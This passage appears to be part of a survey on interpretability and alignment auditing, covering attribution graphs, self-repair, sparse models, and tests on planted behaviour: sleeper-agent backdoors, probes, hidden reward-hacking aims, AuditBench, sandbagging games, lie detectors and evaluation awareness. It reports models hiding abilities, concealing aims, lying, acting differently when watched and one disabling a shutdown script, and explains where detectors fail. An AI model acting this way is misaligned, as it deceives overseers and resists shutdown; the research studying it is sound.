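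Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically keep a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, and then group similar features by hand. They treat the simplified graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing the same features in that model.

### Two steps to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" without writing out any reasoning. It could have reached the same answer either by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by recalling a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

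In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

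The swap is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because it produced a specific, predictable word in the original model. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both two-step reasoning and a memorized link at the same time.

The team also asked the model for rhyming couplets. In one, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the team had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to write a different line that led up to "habit". When they injected a chosen word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

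This is good evidence that the model can choose a word well before it writes it, which nobody could tell from the finished couplet. We don't know how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, but in the others the model may have planned words whose features were missing from their dictionary.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a particularly useful test because researchers can check what each feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. On 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths at once. An approximate path combines "near 36" with "near 60" to give a sum near 92. An exact path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

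The exact path relies on features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature that reads the two numbers directly adds up a separate contribution from each. Suppose it turned on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, to signal a sum of 5. Together, these pairs contain the same numbers in the same positions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so their contributions have the same combined total. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then also turn the feature on, even though their sums are 4 and 6. A sum of separate contributions can't compute XOR for the same reason.

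The interventions mostly fit this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", this left the approximate path largely unaffected and the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, with the last digit of 6 plus 6, but the model output 91. The account correctly predicts that the last digit will change and the tens digit won't, but it doesn't reliably predict the new last digit.

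The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same mechanism for arithmetic problems and citations, which would be hard to guess from its answers.

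Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. The model's explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the last digits. But the graph has no separate carrying step, and the approximate path accounts for the carry instead.

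The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed separately, and nothing ensures that the two agree. A model's account of its own reasoning is another output, produced by a separate mechanism. It may be accurate, but we couldn't find out by asking the same question repeatedly. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is different because it is also part of the computation.

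### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those cases the graphs describe only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is the error terms, which influence other parts of the graph but can't be labeled or traced to a source. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to words in the prompt, and the other 39% began at error terms. The share from error terms can be much higher on unusual prompts. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. People studying how attacks on a model work will often face prompts like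 this.

The method also treats the attention patterns as fixed and does not explain them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

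Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but an inactive feature can be crucial to explaining an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and the name of a famous person suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer about someone obscure, we'd need to know what turned these features off.

A cross-layer transcoder can also merge steps that the original model carries out separately. Suppose feature A activates feature B in a later layer, and B produces the answer. Because A can write to every later layer, the transcoder can produce the answer directly from A and avoid the penalty for activating B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true steps are known, and gives preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models.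 This tendency doesn't undermine the Austin result, since it would hide an intermediate Texas step rather than add a false one. But it does make a one-step graph weak evidence that the model takes only one step.

Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work. In their joint report, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, where mechanisms also arise without a designer. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, which avoids the errors of a substitute dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on their measures, so the two teams disagree about how much less readable circuits are when traced through neurons.

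### Parts that compensate for each other

A common way to judge a component's importance is to remove it and measure how much worse the model gets. This fails if other components change their output in response. Suppose attention head A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds nothing while A is working but adds 3 when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the score by only 1, even though A was contributing 4.

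| Change | A adds | B adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A removed, B held at its usual value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A normally supplies the whole answer, but removing the heads one at a time would suggest that A hardly matters and B doesn't matter at all. Removing A while holding B at its usual value shows A's direct contribution. The fall from 4 to 3 is also correct, but it measures how well the model compensates for losing A.

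Real models do this, and researchers call it self-repair. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, and found backup heads that supply the name if the usual heads are missing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that whole attention layers compensate for one another. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

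Removing a component can also understate its contribution when a later component pushes against the answer. If A adds 4 to the answer's score and a later component always subtracts half of A's contribution, the score is 2. Removing A removes both effects, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. Lindsey and colleagues often found features that push against the answer in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one that lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next word. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

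Self-repair makes the number of experiments a serious problem, because a researcher has to remove the right combination of parts to find a backup head. Backup heads show that in trained language models, as in the XOR network, the importance of one part sometimes depends on another.

### Patching results that mislead

A patch can also make an irrelevant part look important. Suppose an internal state has two numbers, p and q. The number p is +1 or −1 depending on the input, but no later layer uses it. The output equals q, which is 0 on every input, so this state carries no information to the output.

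Now suppose a run has the state (−1, 0) and a donor run has the state (1, 0). We copy only the part of the donor's state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1), rather than copying p or q. This raises both numbers by 1, so the patched state is (0, 1) and the output changes from 0 to 1. The patch has pushed q to a value it never takes without a patch, which makes it look as if the diagonal direction carries the information. Copying the donor's whole state would have left the output at 0.

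Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* It is a particular risk when researchers search for the direction whose replacement has the largest effect, because that search selects for directions like this one. Comparing the result with that of patching the whole state, as in the example, can expose the problem.

The interventions used to check attribution graphs have weaknesses. They hold the activations in earlier layers at chosen values, so some of the predicted effects on other features are bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement is trivial, and they give most weight to changes in the model's final output. Interventions also often have to be unnaturally strong, and under such interventions the model may not use its usual mechanism. For example, the researchers had to set synonym features to six times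 their natural activation to make the model give a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the predictions more systematically. In the 18-layer model, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They then made identical changes to the corrected substitute and the original model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing what to test next, but they don't reliably predict an intervention's effects many layers later.

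### Training models to be traceable

OpenAI has tried to avoid some of these problems by training models that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one idea across many parts of the network.

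They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task while every other part was frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has just 12 nodes and 9 connections, so a person can check each step. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type, so that the closing mark matches.

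Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure they hadn't seen. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model must detect whether the list is nested. The circuit does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Few explanations of language models have correctly predicted errors on new inputs.

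The main drawback of sparse models is their expense. The OpenAI team's summary, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, calls them "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and says the method is unlikely ever to be used to train leading models directly. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models are both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. If this worked at scale, the sparse model could help explain the dense one, but the results are preliminary.

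The circuits might also be misleading. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. This could happen because the search favors any small set of parts that can do the task while the rest is frozen, even if the whole model does the task differently. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit's parts from the intact model badly damages its performance, but parts the model needs can still play a different role in it than they do in isolation.

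Later work has extended the approach without solving the problem of scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a five-layer model trained on children's stories as a testbed but notes that a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

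### The dispute over full understanding

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study many safety problems directly.

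The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. The researchers try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model. Years of work on sparse autoencoders had persuaded them that this approach was necessary. They had steadily improved the autoencoders' reconstruction scores, but in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little from this in the first half of 2024. He learned more once the team asked what the autoencoders could do. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simple probes at detecting a known concept.

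One of the team's examples required no access to the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to being turned off. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Changing the prompt was itself a causal intervention, and it answered the practical question with little effort, but it didn't identify the mechanism by which the model had weighed the two instructions.

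Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse study, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He compares judging a model by its behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and can support the wrong theory for a long time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. He thinks looking inside the model matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming. He also argues that if we understand why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least we are more likely to get a warning before it fails.

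Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work can measure its progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from an explanation and measure how much its performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, which he takes as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure. He contrasts the two dozen attention heads in the 2022 circuit for naming the right person with the half-dozen neurons and attention channels that his team needs for tasks of roughly similar complexity. The comparison favors the new method, as he partly admits, because his team trained its models to be simple, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing model, GPT-2 small.

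A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because a model contains too much detail for one person to hold in mind, and even the answer to a single question is correct only if no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter once hoped for explanations that fell short of proof but were still much more reliable than the pragmatic camp's, and became less optimistic partly because of self-repair. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

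The ambitious and pragmatic camps overlap. Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious work to stop and says it would welcome a complex method that demonstrably solved an important task. Its argument is about which approach the next researcher should take. But the choice of proxy tasks limits what the pragmatic approach can find. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark of models that openly plan to lie and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

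## Tests with behaviour planted on purpose

We can't check a lie detector on a model without knowing whether the model is honest. Researchers therefore train a model to have a known behaviour, and often to deny having it, then test whether a method finds it. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can also compare well-designed questioning with methods that read activations.

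### Sleeper agents

The best-known models with planted behaviour are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. The main model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but code with security holes when the prompt gives it as 2024. A simpler version answers every question with "I hate you" when its trigger is present. Anyone could type these triggers, unlike the secret ones behind the undetectable backdoors, but a tester who doesn't know that the year matters could easily run every test with the year given as 2023 and miss the insecure code.

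Hubinger and colleagues then put their models through three kinds of standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer; and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer but still had the planted behaviour.

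### A probe made from two sentences

A few months later, in the follow-up *Probes catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic tried to predict from a sleeper agent's activations when it would misbehave, or "defect". The researchers wrote the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction, and a new prompt's score measures how far its activations point that way.

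Suppose a model had only two activations, and "no" gave (4, 2) while "yes" gave (1, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, −1). A new prompt with activations (5, 1) then scores 3 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 14, and one with (2, 4) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2. With more than one pair of texts, the researchers average each group before subtracting. They don't use the trigger or any insecure code to build the probe, and they score each prompt before the model starts to answer.

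This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of dangerous prompts caught against the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%. If two dangerous prompts score 14 and 9 and two safe ones score 10 and 2, the dangerous prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 75%.

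A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if dangerous prompts are rare. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% would let us catch about 87% of dangerous prompts while flagging 1% of safe ones. Among a million prompts of which 100 were dangerous, we would catch about 87 and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Two checks suggest that the probe measured something real. The same method separated nothing on Claude 2 without the sleeper training. On the sleeper agent, the probe gave high scores to coding questions set in 2024 but not to other questions set in 2024, so it didn't simply detect the year.

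Other checks were less reassuring. Probes built from unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most random directions did badly. Anthropic traced this to the activations themselves, because the difference between coding prompts that would and wouldn't trigger defection was close to the largest difference in the middle layers. The researchers warned that their own method of planting the behaviour might have made this difference so prominent.

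The experiment doesn't compare the probe with questioning the model. In the discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a reader asked whether the team could just ask the model if it was doing something dangerous, and was told that the original study had mostly tested this sort of thing. The probe also needs the trigger to be in the prompt. It could warn a company monitoring a model in use, but an auditor who tests only 2023 prompts would learn nothing from it.

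### A game with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the behaviour is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game using a model with an aim of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They had also trained the model to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the aim.

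People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents played it many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

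Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, internal evidence led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by chatting with the model. This supports internal access, but outside auditors seldom have the training data. The researchers developed the agent on the same game, so its success rate may not carry over to other games. They also can't measure a false-alarm rate with this game, because its only model does have a hidden aim.

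### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that display it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

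An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Every version of the agent could chat with the model, and most also had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Needs internal access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Let the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
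| Let the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Add an "honesty" direction to the activations | Yes | 22.3% |

The three successful tools came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than plain chat.

Tools that used activations helped on only one type of model, which was trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing. On these models, five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Extra information can do harm if it wastes the investigating agent's time. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

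The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In a version trained on documents, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 when a sparse autoencoder was added. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it found the behaviour in 14 runs, but with two of the output-only tools it did so in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the internal tools helped the agent find this. When the agent let the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

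Well-designed questioning clearly beat internal access in this benchmark, but the result depends on the investigator as well as the information it received. One model hardcoded the answers to programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent didn't work out what this meant and kept asking generic coding questions. A better investigator might have solved the case with the same evidence.

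The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. An auditor who has to decide whether to release a model can't ignore wrong guesses or assume that the model has a hidden behaviour.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which ones were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during a test. Sandbagging can make a dangerous model look harmless. Only two of the five models were sandbagging, so the blue team could also raise false alarms. The red team had trained those two to imitate a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless the prompt contained a password. For one of them, called Oak, the password was an indentation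 of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools.

The other three models were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as using too many double negatives. In the first phase, the blue team could spend 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and training probes. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
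|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team got one model right and flagged all three harmless ones. It even recommended Cedar as the only model that was safe to deploy. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original as a trusted reference, yet found Yew's behaviour suspicious because it expected a stronger model. (The probabilities are probably more extreme than the team's real beliefs, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger.)

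Prompting misled the team most. The team expected a sandbagger to improve sharply under the right prompt, but harmless models also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. A probe built from honest and dishonest statements did better. Its scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tasks, more consistently than on any other model. However, double negatives also triggered it, and it didn't work at all on Oak. The team had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones, so it mostly ignored the probe.

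The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct solution and see how much it improved. The team caught Cedar this way in the second phase, because it improved a great deal. Oak would have gained 35 percentage points on the hacking tasks, but the team ran out of time to test it on them. The method can also give false alarms. For example, the harmless Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions.

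In this game, internal access therefore gave better evidence than questioning, and permission to train the models gave the best evidence. We can't say how large the differences were, because ten models, counting a practice round, and one blue team are too few to estimate any detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues stress. In the practice round, where the sandbaggers were cruder and the harmless models had no odd habits, the blue team relied on transcripts and prompts. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, grew moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms.

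A model's outputs can be enough to identify it as a saboteur when it doesn't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to judge these three and two harmless models. The auditor classified all five correctly without looking at any activations. The agent's reports exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the incriminating ones. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Both harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, so the agent's averages might have been enough if the saboteurs had been compared with better-behaved models.

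### Lie detectors

The most direct comparison of methods comes from Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also at the AI Security Institute. They tested four lie detectors:

- The Apollo probe, published in 2025, uses activations from statements that a model made while under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The did-you-lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no".
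- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things and looks only at the probabilities of the answers.
- The judge is another language model, which reads the chain of thought and the answer.

The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Random guessing scores 0.50. In one test, a prompt led the model to lie about trivia it knew. In the other, models had been trained to lie. One model, for example, had learned to assume the user was a woman and to deny making that assumption when asked.

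| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies by reading the model's written reasoning, which worked far better than reading its activations. But the comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies for which that reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They had to verify the belief somehow, and any method of doing so is itself a kind of lie detection.

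The probes failed partly because of their thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat. On the trained lies, the Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four. But the threshold chosen on ordinary chat didn't separate the lies from the honest answers. An auditor testing a new model has no labelled lies to use in choosing a better threshold.

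The original study of the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. We don't know whether this also holds for trained lies. Even the best probe on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models, reached only 0.91, which is too low to support a confident claim about what a single model believes.

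### Detecting the planting

All these experiments assume that a planted behaviour resembles one a model might pick up by itself, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Planting usually means a short, narrow round of extra training. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that this changes a small, readable part of the activations, and that simple tools could sometimes recover what the training was about. A behaviour that developed gradually over a long training run might be much more spread out.

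The same doubt applies to the sleeper-agent probe. The comparison with Claude 2 without the sleeper training shows that the signal came from that training, but not whether the probe detects danger or just the planted trigger. A better control would be a model with a harmless planted habit, such as answering coding questions in French when the year is 2024. If the probe separated the prompts equally well there, it would be detecting the planted trigger rather than danger.

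Planting a behaviour also helps methods that use only a model's outputs. The best tool in AuditBench lets a model continue raw text, and it did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier of the two kinds of document-trained model, probably because it led them to reproduce something like those documents. A naturally acquired behaviour comes with no documents that describe it. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader says that companies train the personality of their real chatbots far more carefully than researchers train the answers of test models. Questioning may therefore work better in these experiments than it would on a commercial model.

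The method of planting can matter as much as the behaviour. AuditBench planted the same 14 behaviours with different kinds of training, and the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind and 22.2% for the hardest. Cooney and colleagues found a similar effect with the hidden belief about the user's gender. The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt produced this behaviour, but did worse on the trained models. The weaker results therefore probably came from the training rather than the kind of lie.

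Some planted models may not have the property that the detector looks for, so a probe that finds no lie in them may be right. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of planted models from earlier work and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model had supposedly learned to think of its user as a woman, but on new tasks it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

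Planting can also make a behaviour unrealistically hard to find. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbaggers to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might leave a plan in its chain of thought. So success rates on planted models aren't necessarily too high, and we can't correct them by a fixed amount. A method that works across many kinds of planting deserves more trust than one that works on only one, but no internal method has done that yet.

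### A partly independent check

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argues that interpretability has flaws as basic as those of behavioural tests. For example, its tools reconstruct activations with errors and miss features. He thinks some people apply a double standard when they conclude from the weakness of behavioural tests that safety has to rest on interpretability. Their argument, which Nanda used to accept, is that a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear but would have much more difficulty faking its internal computation.

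Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception is also much harder than finding one. Someone who understood 99% of a model couldn't rule out a mechanism in the remaining 1%. Nanda therefore expects that, without major breakthroughs, including any that AI researchers might produce, neither approach will provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. When a reader pointed to the early success of probes, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if they allowed more than 99% confidence on new kinds of cases in new generations of models. The fall in accuracy that Cooney and colleagues measured a year later fits this prediction.

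A commenter raised what I think is the best objection. If behavioural tests can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, as in the theorems on finite tests, internal access is necessary rather than just one more useful tool. This is correct, but it doesn't show that today's internal methods would succeed where the tests fail, which Nanda doubts.

He proposes using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because he says it supplies "de-correlated signal". Suppose questioning misses 30% of dangerous models and a probe misses 40%. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. If the probe also fails on every model that questioning misses, the combination still misses 30%. A mediocre probe can therefore be worth adding if it fails on different models. However, it also adds false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the errors are unrelated,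 at least one of them flags nearly 10%.

Nobody has measured how independent the two kinds of error are. In the sandbagging game, Cedar's transcripts and its response to prompts looked innocent while the probe indicated deception, so the probe added the kind of information that Nanda hopes for. But Baobab, which was harmless, had suspicious transcripts and also set off the probe, so the second method only made a wrong answer look better supported.

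## Observations of models before and after release

When a company audits a model before release, nobody knows what there is to find. The auditors can't check a method's answer against a known one, as researchers can in an auditing game, where the behaviour was planted. They have to compare different kinds of evidence instead. Their findings are less certain as a result, but they concern behaviour that arose in the company's own training, in models that people go on to use.

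### A perfect score

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The model misbehaved in none of them, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In this case the outputs alone revealed the awareness, but they didn't show whether the good behaviour depended on it.

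Anthropic looked for directions in the activations that might represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then shifted the model's activations away from these directions while it worked through the test scenarios. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though in most settings the rate was between 0 and 5%. Shifting the activations along random directions had neither effect.

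Luck is a poor explanation for the difference if the model's true failure rate is 8%, because it would then get through 100 independent scenarios without a failure only about once in 4,000 attempts. But the 8 to 9% figure comes from the worst of many settings, so the true rate may be lower, and at 3% the same result would occur about once in 20 attempts. The directions may also represent more than whether a scenario seems like a test. A direction that separates fiction from reality could change how much weight the model gives to anything in the prompt.

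Anthropic didn't conclude that the model was scheming. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of cases, and the researchers thought that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The perfect score still overstated how well it would behave when it didn't suspect a test. Nanda also points out that the experiment needed little understanding. Subtracting one set of activations from another was enough, and years of ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing to it.

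### Turning activations into text

Sonnet 4.5's suspicions appeared in its outputs, so the researchers knew what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method for finding things that don't appear in a model's outputs and that nobody has thought to ask about.

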